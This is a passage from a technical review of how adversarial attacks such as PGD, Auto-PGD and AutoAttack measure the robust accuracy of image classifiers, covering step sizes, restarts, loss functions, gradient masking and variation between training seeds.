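The red value from the earlier example, which starts at 100/255 and may lie anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255, also shows why the step size matters. Suppose that the loss is highest when this value is 105/255 and falls on both sides. (In a real attack the best value would shift as the other 12,287 numbers change.) With steps of 0.1 levels, 20 steps take the value only to 102, three levels short of the peak. With steps of 16 levels, the value jumps to 108, then to 92, then back to 108, so it never gets closer than three levels to the peak. Steps of two levels take it to 102, 104 and 106, after which it alternates between 104 and 106. Both are one level from the peak, and further steps of the same size can't bring it closer.

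Large steps explore the box quickly and small ones find the top of a peak, so a sensible search starts with the former and ends with the latter. Croce and Hein built this into Auto-PGD, whose user sets only the total number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the box. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step attack the checkpoints therefore fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

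- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a search jumping back and forth over a peak. For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. The second detects a search moving in cycles, where many steps raise the loss but only make up for steps that lowered it. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. With ε = 8/255, four halvings bring the step size from 16/255 to 1/255.

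Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so that each move combines the new step with part of the previous one. If $z^{(k+1)}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the attack moves to

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\right),$$

where Π is again the projection onto the box. The extra term damps the jumps while the steps are still large.

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with PGD at fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100, on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The PGD runs lasted 1,000 steps and used the same momentum term as Auto-PGD, so the difference lay in the step-size rule. At every step size, PGD levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

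They then attacked 43 published models, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left a lower robust accuracy than the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the models. The strongest single version, with momentum and a step size of ε/4, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. The table gives the results, in per cent, for five CIFAR-10 models under plain PGD and Auto-PGD. Of the training methods in the table, free adversarial training saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the attack and the model, and feature scattering is a defence that Zhang and Wang published in 2019.

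| Training method | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pre-training | 57.24 | 57.13 | 57.88 | 57.00 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 55.24 | 56.24 | 55.08 |
| PGD-AT | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.56 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 | 43.30 |
| Feature scattering | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 | 62.03 |

For the first three models, PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 gives accuracies less than 0.3 points higher than Auto-PGD does. At ε = 8/255, this step is 2/255, the size You and Lee used. Croce and Hein's average difference of 0.84 points is larger mainly because it includes models on which fixed steps do much worse.

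The ranking of PGD-AT and free adversarial training depends on the step size. With steps of ε/4, the most common choice, free adversarial training leads by 0.77 points. With steps of ε/10, PGD-AT leads by 0.48, and under Auto-PGD it leads by 1.26, so the ranking at ε/4 is wrong. The two networks have the same design, and the attacks used the same 10,000 images, the same loss and the same number of steps and restarts.

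Feature scattering is an exception to almost all of these findings. Steps of 2ε work worst on the other four models but best on this one, where they find many adversarial examples that even Auto-PGD misses. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so that its gradient is of little use, which is known as gradient masking. Steps as wide as the box would then succeed because they amount to a partly informed random search. When robust accuracy varies by ten points with the step size, it suggests that none of the figures is close to the model's true robust accuracy.

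### Random restarts

PGD can also miss an adversarial example because it started in the wrong place. A restart gives it another chance. If a single run breaks an image with probability $q$, and the runs are independent, the image survives $r$ runs with probability

$$(1-q)^r.$$

The expected robust accuracy after $r$ runs is the average of this quantity over all test images, each with its own $q$. Take an invented model for which 20% of the images never break, 4% break with $q=0.2$, and the remaining 76% always break. Its robust accuracy after $r$ runs is, in per cent,

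$$20+4\times0.8^r.$$

Robust accuracy is 23.2% after one run of the attack, 21.3% after five and about 20.4% after ten. A single run overestimates by 3.2 points the robust accuracy that would eventually remain with more runs.

Now suppose that a baseline has the same 20% of unbreakable images, but its 4% of uncertain images break with $q=0.5$. After one run the baseline scores 22.0%, so the first model appears to be 1.2 points better. The lead falls to 0.4 points after ten runs and to less than 0.05 after 20. The two models are equally robust, and the first is only harder to attack from a random starting point, but a table of PGD results from one run would show a gain of more than one point.

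A curve that flattens after ten restarts can also start falling again much later. Suppose that for 2% of the images, each restart succeeds with probability $q=0.001$. Ten restarts then lower accuracy by only 0.02 points, while a thousand break 63% of these images and lower it by about 1.3 points. The first ten restarts are too few to reveal whether such images exist.

A few restarts change robust accuracy little for models whose gradients guide the attack well. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy once and with five restarts. The extra runs lowered accuracy by 0.19 points for PGD-AT, 0.20 for TRADES and 0.23 for adversarial pre-training. They lowered it by 2.4 points for feature scattering, which again suggests that its gradients guide the attack poorly.

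Yang and colleagues found a larger effect when they tried 10, 20 and 50 restarts on CIFAR-10, with 100 steps per run. At a step size of 2/255, the accuracy of their PGD-AT baseline fell from 43.4% with 10 restarts to 42.7% with 20 and 41.7% with 50. The last 30 restarts lowered it by a full point, so it had not levelled off. ME-Net fell further, from 48.7% to 44.8%, so its lead shrank from 5.3 points to 3.1. Part of ME-Net's drop may come from its random mask, which makes it misclassify some images occasionally. Each extra run adds another chance of such an error, even if the attack doesn't search any better.

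The step size mattered less with more restarts, since extra attempts can partly make up for a poor step size. With 10 restarts, the baseline's accuracy was 0.6 points higher at a step size of 8/255 than at 2/255, but with 50 restarts the difference was only 0.2 points.

### A thousand restarts on 1,000 images

The most thorough restart test in this group was run on the pre-trained model in the table above, from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019). They trained a network adversarially on a small-format version of ImageNet, then continued on CIFAR-10 for five passes over the data. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch. With 100 steps and no restarts, accuracy fell only to 57.2%, so the attack appeared to have converged. But when Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator,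 used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, presumably because the attack takes so much computation. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, it needs up to 100,000 gradients per image, 5,000 times as many as PGD-20 with a single run. At an accuracy of 52.9%, the standard error on 1,000 images is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 56%. The 57.2% came from all 10,000 images and lies outside that interval, so an unlucky subset probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But the data fit a drop of one point about as well as a drop of seven.

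Hendrycks and colleagues could have removed most of this uncertainty by also reporting the 100-step accuracy on the same 1,000 images. If the first run is one of the thousand restarts, the others can only lower the accuracy. The drop is then the share of images that the model classifies correctly after the first run but misclassifies under a later restart. If there were 43 such images, the standard error of the drop would be about 0.6 percentage points.

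Another reason for caution is that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state which loss Mosbach used. Croce and Hein's result for the same model suggests that restarts alone would have lowered accuracy less. Going from one run to five lowered it by 0.23 points, and a thousand runs is a little more than four successive fivefold increases. If each increase had the same effect, accuracy would fall by about one point, to 56.2%. This extrapolation is crude, since images with a very small $q$ would make the later increases reduce accuracy more. However, AutoAttack, which also uses other losses, left the model with 54.92% on the full test set. The 52.9% is probably the combined result of restarts, a somewhat unfavourable subset and perhaps a different loss.

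Even so, pre-training clearly helps. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that 52.9% is still 7.1 points above the baseline's accuracy under a much weaker attack. A new method that led by one point would end up more than three points behind if the same 4.3-point drop applied only to it.

### Newer search rules

Later attacks improve on Auto-PGD's search. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, tested the ReACG attack on 30 of the strongest public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used margin-type losses instead of cross-entropy and gave each attack the same loss, starting point and 100 steps, so that only the search rule differed.

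Auto-PGD follows the sign of the current gradient. ReACG builds on an earlier attack, ACG, which follows the sign of a running direction

$$s^{(k)}=g^{(k)}+\beta^{(k)}s^{(k-1)},$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient and $\beta^{(k)}$ sets how much of the previous direction to keep. In ACG this weight sometimes reached about 500, so large that the new gradient hardly affected the direction and the attack kept searching the same way. ReACG rescales the weight when it becomes too large. It also waits until 43% of the steps have passed, instead of 22%, before it first considers halving the step size. Both changes make the search range more widely over the box.

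ReACG typically lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points compared with Auto-PGD, which is almost as much as the gains under discussion. The difference varied between models, so the choice of attack can substantially change the gap between two models even when their order stays the same. Under Auto-PGD with a margin loss, a CIFAR-10 defence by Bai and colleagues that combines two networks scored 69.42%, and a single network by Wang and colleagues scored 68.28%. Under ReACG the first scored 70.10% and the second 67.77%, so the lead grew from 1.14 points to 2.33. Using each model's lower score gives a lead of 1.65 points.

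Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and ReACG with 50 to 1,000 steps, and accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose. Extra random restarts also kept lowering accuracy under both attacks. On the CIFAR models, ReACG was the stronger attack up to about 200 steps, but ACG was stronger at 400 and beyond. On the ImageNet models, ReACG was stronger throughout. Even for recent models, then, a 100-step search misses some adversarial examples, and the best search rule for one number of steps may not be the best for another.

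### Repeating the same attack

The restart formula also gives the size of the noise that random starting points add to a measured accuracy. An image that breaks with probability $q$ contributes a variance of $q(1-q)$ to the number of surviving images, and images that always or never break contribute nothing. In the invented example, 400 of the 10,000 images have $q=0.2$, so the standard deviation is

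$$\sqrt{400\times0.2\times0.8}=8\ \text{images},$$

or 0.08 points. The noise in the difference between two such models is 0.11 points. It would be hard to make it much larger. Even if every one of the 10,000 images broke with probability one half, the standard deviation for one model would be only 50 images, or 0.5 points. A one-point gain is therefore very unlikely to come from lucky starting points alone.

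Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from a weak attack, which always overstates robust accuracy. Attacking the invented model 100 times and averaging the results would give 23.2%, with a standard error of less than 0.01 points. Counting an image as robust only if it survived all 100 of those runs would give 20.0%. The average is a very precise estimate of how often one run fails, but the second figure comes closer to measuring robustness. A small "±" next to a PGD accuracy is therefore not evidence of a strong attack if it comes from repeated attacks on one network.

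For example, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 57.2% robust accuracy for the pre-trained model with 100 steps and no restarts. In Croce and Hein's separate tests, a single run of Auto-PGD gave 57.23%, and plain PGD with five restarts gave 57.24% or 57.13%, depending on which of the two smaller step sizes they used. These four figures agree to within about 0.1 points, but all are more than two points above the 54.92% measured with AutoAttack.

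## Attack experiments: changing the loss and combining attacks

The attacks behind those four matching figures differed in step size and restarts, but almost certainly all maximised cross-entropy. Each attack changes an image to increase this loss, but the loss can be high even when the model classifies the image correctly. If increasing the loss moves the image into a part of the box where the model still classifies it correctly, more steps only move it further into that part.

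### Three losses

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $y$ the correct class, and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$ the logits in descending order. The probability of class $i$ is $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Most attacks maximise one of three losses:

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

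$$\mathrm{CW}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y,$$

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

CE is cross-entropy. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner (2017), is a margin loss. It is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides that margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits.

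The gradient of cross-entropy, rearranged slightly from the form Croce and Hein give, is

$$\nabla\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y).$$

Each term in the sum points towards one wrong class, and its weight is the probability the model currently gives that class. A cross-entropy step therefore combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, while a CW step uses only the direction towards the highest-scoring one.

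An invented classifier with three classes (goldfish, orange and bus) shows how the compromise can fail. Suppose only one pixel value matters, and two photographs of goldfish start with the same logits: 2.0 for goldfish, 1.5 for orange and 1.2 for bus. As the pixel value moves towards either edge of its allowed range, the goldfish logit stays at 2.0 and the other two change linearly.

| Photograph | Wrong class | Logit at lower edge | Logit in the original | Logit at upper edge |
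|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orange | 0.98 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| A | Bus | 1.95 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| B | Orange | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| B | Bus | 2.05 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

In photograph A, the attack can succeed only by changing the prediction to orange. Raising the pixel value to the upper edge gives orange a logit of 2.02, just above goldfish, while the logit for bus never exceeds 1.95. But cross-entropy moves the value down, towards bus, because bus has the stronger pull, which is a class's probability multiplied by its logit gain. Orange has a probability of 0.295 and gains 0.52 on the way up, for a pull of 0.153, while bus has a probability of 0.219 and gains 0.75 on the way down, for a pull of 0.164. The attack stops at the lower edge, where the model still predicts goldfish, and further steps would change nothing. Cross-entropy is 0.84 there and 0.80 at the upper edge, so the attack fails even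 though it has found the true maximum of its loss. CW succeeds because it raises the logit of orange, the strongest wrong class.

On photograph B the results are reversed. Cross-entropy again pushes towards bus and this time succeeds, while CW raises orange only to 1.95 and fails. DLR behaves like CW on both photographs. An attack that targeted each wrong class in turn would succeed on both.

The cross-entropy attack on photograph A would have succeeded from a random start somewhat above the original value. Restarts probably help less often on real images, because a random start shifts 12,288 numbers independently and most of the effects on the logits cancel.

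Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 also show that neither loss always gives the stronger attack. On a PGD-AT model, one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 44.75%, while five runs with DLR reduced it to 46.03%. On a TRADES model, DLR was stronger, with a robust accuracy of 54.04% compared with 55.28% for cross-entropy.

### Vanishing gradients and gradient masking

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient are the probabilities of the wrong classes, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this shrinkage matters only because computers round very small numbers to zero. Multiplying every logit in the goldfish example by 1,000 would not change the classifier's answer for any image, but it would reduce the probability of orange to about $e^{-500}$, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision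 arithmetic can hold. The computed gradient would then be exactly zero, and PGD's steps would leave the image unchanged.

Croce and Hein found that the gradient of a CIFAR-10 defence published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 was zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the same attack lowered accuracy far more. Without that correction, Auto-PGD reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% to only 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a version of DLR. DLR avoids the problem because multiplying all the logits by a constant scales its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

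Changing the loss cannot fix some causes of gradient masking. A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations inside the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which activations are kept, so the output jumps in a way the gradient does not reflect. One gradient-based attack caused no new misclassifications, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. A random search that used no gradients reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and a longer version reduced it to 8.0% on a subset of 500 images.

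Masking need not be this severe to matter. On just 100 of the 10,000 test images, it could account for an entire one-point gain.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Since different attacks fail on different images, Croce and Hein combined four of them in AutoAttack. They run in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 steps. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.
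3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also aims at nine classes. It looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer and succeeds if that change fits within ε.
4. Square Attack makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores and makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

For a target class $t$, the loss in the second attack is

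$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

An image counts as robust only if the model survives all four attacks $A_1,\dots,A_4$:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{AA}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{4}\mathbf 1\{f(A_k(x_i))=y_i\}.$$

The combined accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the four separate accuracies, and it falls below the lowest when the attacks break different images. For Croce and Hein's PGD-AT model, the four attacks alone left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%. For the TRADES model, the targeted DLR attack alone left 53.10%, and adding the other three lowered that by only 0.02 points. On models like these, targeted attacks break nearly all the images that the full set breaks, and the gradient-free search is included mainly for cases like Xiao's.

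AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 199 wrong classes on Tiny ImageNet. Its search is therefore less exhaustive on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where researchers have used it most.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the amount of computation depends on how robust the model is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured it in queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A CIFAR-10 model with no robust images needed about 195 queries per image, and one with a robust accuracy of 66.5% needed 6,558. These figures imply nearly 10,000 queries for an image that no attack breaks. That suggests an average of about 1,800 queries per image for a Tiny ImageNet model with 18% robust accuracy, compared with 40 for PGD-20.

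### A gain of 2.63 points under six attacks

A Tiny ImageNet table in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets readers separate the effect of more steps from the effect of other attacks. The paper adds a small module, A3, to existing networks. A3 learns to split a network's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between the image and the logits, into two groups. It weakens them by multiplying one group by $f$ and the other by $1-f$, where $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much of the total activation each group holds. During training, A3 also amplifies a second copy of the activations, and the loss is lower when the weakened copy gives better answers than the amplified one.

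The table gives results, in per cent, for an 18-layer network trained with ordinary PGD-AT. "C&W" is a 30-step attack with the margin loss. "Ensemble" applies the worst-case rule to the unmodified image, a one-step attack, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

| | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 50.33 | 20.34 | 19.91 | 18.96 | 17.49 | 16.42 |
| PGD-AT with A3 | 51.10 | 22.97 | 22.02 | 21.32 | 19.78 | 18.25 |
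| Gain (points) | 0.77 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 1.83 |

The baseline's robust accuracy falls by 3.92 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. Only 0.43 points of this drop come from the 80 extra PGD steps, and the other 3.49 come from changing the attack. The A3 model's accuracy falls by 4.72 points, of which 0.95 come from more steps and 3.77 from other attacks. Combining attacks helps because they succeed on different images. The ensemble column shows that, against the baseline, C&W fails on at least 147 images where another attack in the ensemble succeeds, even though C&W is the strongest of these attacks on its own.

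A3 loses 0.80 points of its lead in the process, and most of that loss (0.52 points) comes from the extra PGD steps. The step size may partly explain this. Gonçalves and colleagues used steps of ε/10, so a pixel value needs ten steps to move from the middle of its allowed range to the edge and all twenty to cross the range, which leaves PGD-20 few steps to change direction. A3 still leads by 1.83 points, or 183 images, under AutoAttack. Sampling noise in a test set of 10,000 images cannot explain a lead that large, however many of the images are discordant.

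The gain does not always shrink under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 on two networks, each with three training methods: PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, a 2020 method that emphasizes misclassified images. A3's gain was smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 in four of the six combinations, by 0.25 to 0.80 points, and larger in the other two, by 0.36 and 0.40 points.

Gonçalves and colleagues also trained the same 18-layer network with seven earlier modules. Their gains over plain PGD-AT, in points, are closer in size to the gains that most papers report:

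| Module | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.22 | −1.23 |
| FTA2C | 0.35 | −1.12 |
| FSR | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| CIFS | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| RiFT | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| EMFF | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| FPCM | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| A3 | 2.63 | 1.83 |

Five of the modules gained less than one percentage point under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, three of these made the network less robust than the baseline, and the other two kept a gain of about 20 images. The three modules with larger gains all stayed above the baseline, though FPCM's gain shrank by almost two thirds.

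Changing the attack can also reverse the order of two modules. On the larger network with MART, A3 led EMFF by 0.84 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 0.66 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, A3 led by 0.06 points under PGD-20 and trailed by 0.92 under AutoAttack. The claim by Gonçalves and colleagues that A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy with all three training methods is therefore wrong for the larger network on Tiny ImageNet.

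### Seventeen ImageNet models

The modules in that table all come from one laboratory's training runs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares models from many laboratories. It measures the accuracy of seventeen public ImageNet models, published between 2020 and 2024, under PGD-100 and AutoAttack, with a budget of 4/255 and the same 1,000 images for every model. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack for all seventeen, by between 1.1 and 6.0 points, with a median difference of 2.5. The table below shows six of them, with accuracy in per cent.

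| Model | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-50-2 by Chen | 48.4 | 42.4 | 6.0 |
| XCiT-S12 by Debenedetti | 46.0 | 43.1 | 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T by Singh | 55.1 | 50.1 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B by Singh | 57.9 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| Swin-L by Rodriguez-Munoz | 58.9 | 55.5 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L by Singh | 61.6 | 60.5 | 1.1 |

Two pairs of models change order when the attack changes from PGD-100 to AutoAttack. Chen's model leads Debenedetti's by 2.4 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Rodriguez-Munoz's Swin-L leads Singh's ViT-B by exactly one point under PGD-100 but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack.

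With 1,000 images, these reversals are weak evidence of which model is better in general. A lead of 0.7 points is seven images, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models had at most 12 discordant images. The evidence that the gaps differ between models is stronger. If all seventeen models had the same true gap of about three points, the choice of images would spread the measured gaps with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.2. So PGD-100 overstates robust accuracy by different amounts for different models, and the differences are often as large as one point.

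PGD-100 still ranks models well when their robust accuracies are far apart. Reznik and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.994 between the two attacks, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. But the seventeen models span 22 points under PGD-100, so most pairs are too far apart for a change of a few points to reverse their order. Only nine pairs lie within one point of each other. Under AutoAttack, seven of these keep their order, one becomes a tie and one reverses. The gaps can also change in size. ConvNeXt-T trails ConvNeXt-S, another of Singh's models, by 1.0 point under PGD-100 and by 3.5 under AutoAttack. In this small group, PGD usually identifies the better of two close models but is a poor measure of the gap between them.

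### Switching losses during an attack

Targeting nine classes in turn takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a single run that does nearly as well. In a 2026 conference paper, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity combined two losses in one run of Auto-PGD. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the gradient at the starting point and DLR from then on. Auto-PGD's first step is as wide as the box of allowed perturbations, so the starting gradient probably strongly affects where the search begins. Variant B swaps the two losses. Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, then switches to ordinary DLR once that class stops changing between steps.

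The experiments used a large Tiny ImageNet model with 65.19% clean accuracy. Each attack run took 100 steps at ε = 8/255, and all the attacks used the same step-size rule.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.43 | 648 |
| Variant B (DLR, then cross-entropy) | 36.45 | 648 |
| DLR | 32.52 | 647 |
| Variant A (cross-entropy, then DLR) | 31.44 | 648 |
| Variant A+ | 31.40 | 648 |
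| Targeted DLR | 31.28 | 3,294 |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers accuracy by 4.91 points in the same time. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR lowers it by another 1.08 points, which happens to equal You and Lee's gain. Variant A+ comes within 0.12 points of the targeted attack in a fifth of the time.

The total gap between cross-entropy and targeted DLR is 6.15 points here. For networks of the same design, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found gaps of 2.99 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.25 on CIFAR-100. More classes may give cross-entropy more wrong directions to average over. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was 4.25 points on a dataset of house numbers that, like CIFAR-10, has only ten classes. Whatever the cause, a table that reports only cross-entropy attacks leaves more room for error on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

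### From one budget to a curve

All these attacks ask whether an image survives a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong. If $d_i$ is the size of the smallest such change that the attack finds for image $i$, then

$$\hat\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{d_i>\varepsilon\}$$

gives the measured robust accuracy at every budget, which is again an upper bound.

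Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks by taking the smallest $d_i$ that any of them found for each image. They built each combination step by step, adding the queries that improved the curve most relative to their number, and stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. They built the ensembles on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on another 13. For the kind of budget used here, the largest ensemble approximated the whole curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. At AutoAttack's usual budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and its robust accuracies were on average 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't properly test models with gradient masking, because the attacks rely entirely on gradients.

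A curve lets a reader express a gain in accuracy as a change in budget. Draw a horizontal line from the baseline's accuracy at 8/255 to the new model's curve, and the point where they meet is the budget at which the new model does equally well. For a small gain $\Delta$, the extra budget is approximately

$$\Delta\varepsilon\approx\frac{\Delta}{|\rho'(\varepsilon)|},$$

where $\rho'(\varepsilon)$ is the slope of the curve. You and Lee's results allow a rough estimate. Their baseline falls from 43.15% without an attack to 21.67% at 8/255, an average of 2.7 points per brightness level. On a straight line, a one-point gain is worth about 0.4 levels. If the curve flattens as the budget grows, as it would if accuracy fell by the same proportion with each level, one point is worth about 0.5 levels. Either way, the new model withstands a budget of roughly 8.5/255 as well as the baseline withstands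 8/255. The difference is less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record in a pixel value.

In the same figures, the baseline leads by 2.15 points at a budget of zero and the new model leads by 1.08 at 8/255, so the two curves must cross. If the curves are straight lines between these points, they cross at about 5.3/255. Below that budget, the baseline would classify more images correctly under attack.

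Scionis and colleagues compared ImageNet models under AutoAttack. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, one model had a robust accuracy of 53.9% and another had 45.2%, but the second had higher robust accuracy at larger budgets. When they varied the budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

### Reasons to keep reporting PGD

The most practical argument for PGD is that it takes less compute. A researcher who wants to follow robust accuracy throughout training may need to attack the model after every pass over the data, and AutoAttack is too slow for that because it needs roughly 45 times as many queries as PGD-20. The argument is much weaker for the final table, which needs only one evaluation per model. The baseline took You and Lee 11.29 hours to train, while Variant A+ attacked a much larger Tiny ImageNet model in under 11 minutes on a single fast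 processor. Limited compute is a reason to choose an efficient attack, but cross-entropy PGD is no longer the best attack available for the compute it uses.

PGD figures also allow comparison with older papers that report only those, but attacks with the same label can differ. You and Lee's PGD-20 takes steps of ε/4, while Gonçalves and colleagues use steps of ε/10. The two papers' PGD-AT baselines, both 18-layer networks, score 21.67% and 20.34%, respectively. Comparing You and Lee's new model with the other paper's baseline would give a gain of 2.41 points, more than twice the gain over its own baseline. Differences in training probably account for much of the gap between the baselines, so the two tables would not be interchangeable even if the attacks were identical.

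The best argument for reporting PGD accuracy is that comparing it with accuracy under stronger attacks is informative. On CIFAR-10, A3 raised the 18-layer network's accuracy by 9.54 points under PGD-20 and by 3.00 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result alone shows a solid improvement, but the two results together also show that the module makes cross-entropy attacks much less effective, which is a reason to look for gradient masking. This argument supports reporting both results, not relying on PGD alone.

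A weak attack can show that a new model is less robust than a baseline, but not that it is more robust. Scionis and colleagues point out that further queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy. If the new model already scores lower under a weak attack than the baseline does under a strong one, there is no need to run the strong attack on the new model. On Tiny ImageNet this shortcut will seldom apply to close competitors, because accuracy is typically four to six points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack.

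## Repeated training runs: how much robust accuracy varies with the seed

A stronger attack gives a better estimate of how robust one network is, but each training run of a method produces a somewhat different network. A one-point gain is evidence for a method only if it is large compared with the variation in robust accuracy between runs.

### What a seed changes

The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator used in training. It determines the network's starting parameters, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips applied to them (data augmentation). In adversarial training, it usually also determines PGD's starting points. The seed standard deviation is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs that differ only in the seed.

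Jordan tested which of these choices matters most for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. He gave the starting parameters, the data order and the augmentation separate seeds and varied one at a time. After 64 epochs (passes over the training data), varying only the starting parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying all three gave 0.160. He then kept every seed fixed and multiplied a single parameter by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, two networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Training evidently magnifies any small difference until the two runs differ about as much as runs with different seeds.

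Giving the baseline and the new method the same seed therefore does little to make the comparison fairer. A new loss function changes the first update, which is a much larger disturbance than Jordan's, so the two runs probably diverge as far as they would with different seeds.

McNemar's test compares only one run of each method, so a difference it detects could come from a better method or a lucky seed. Distinguishing the two requires training each method repeatedly with different seeds.

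### Three runs per method on Tiny ImageNet

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained every method in their main comparison three times. Their own method, RAAT, changes adversarial training in two ways. For training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to fool the model, RAAT trains on that smaller perturbation instead of the full one. It also makes two augmented copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results, then penalises the model if its prediction for the blend differs from the blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. A variant called RAAT++ builds on MART's loss instead of cross-entropy.

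The table gives their Tiny ImageNet results for an 18-layer network, in per cent. Cons-AT is an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked copies of the same image.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.32 ± 0.12 | 21.75 ± 0.20 | 17.07 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | 46.75 ± 0.28 | 21.62 ± 0.37 | 16.60 ± 0.38 |
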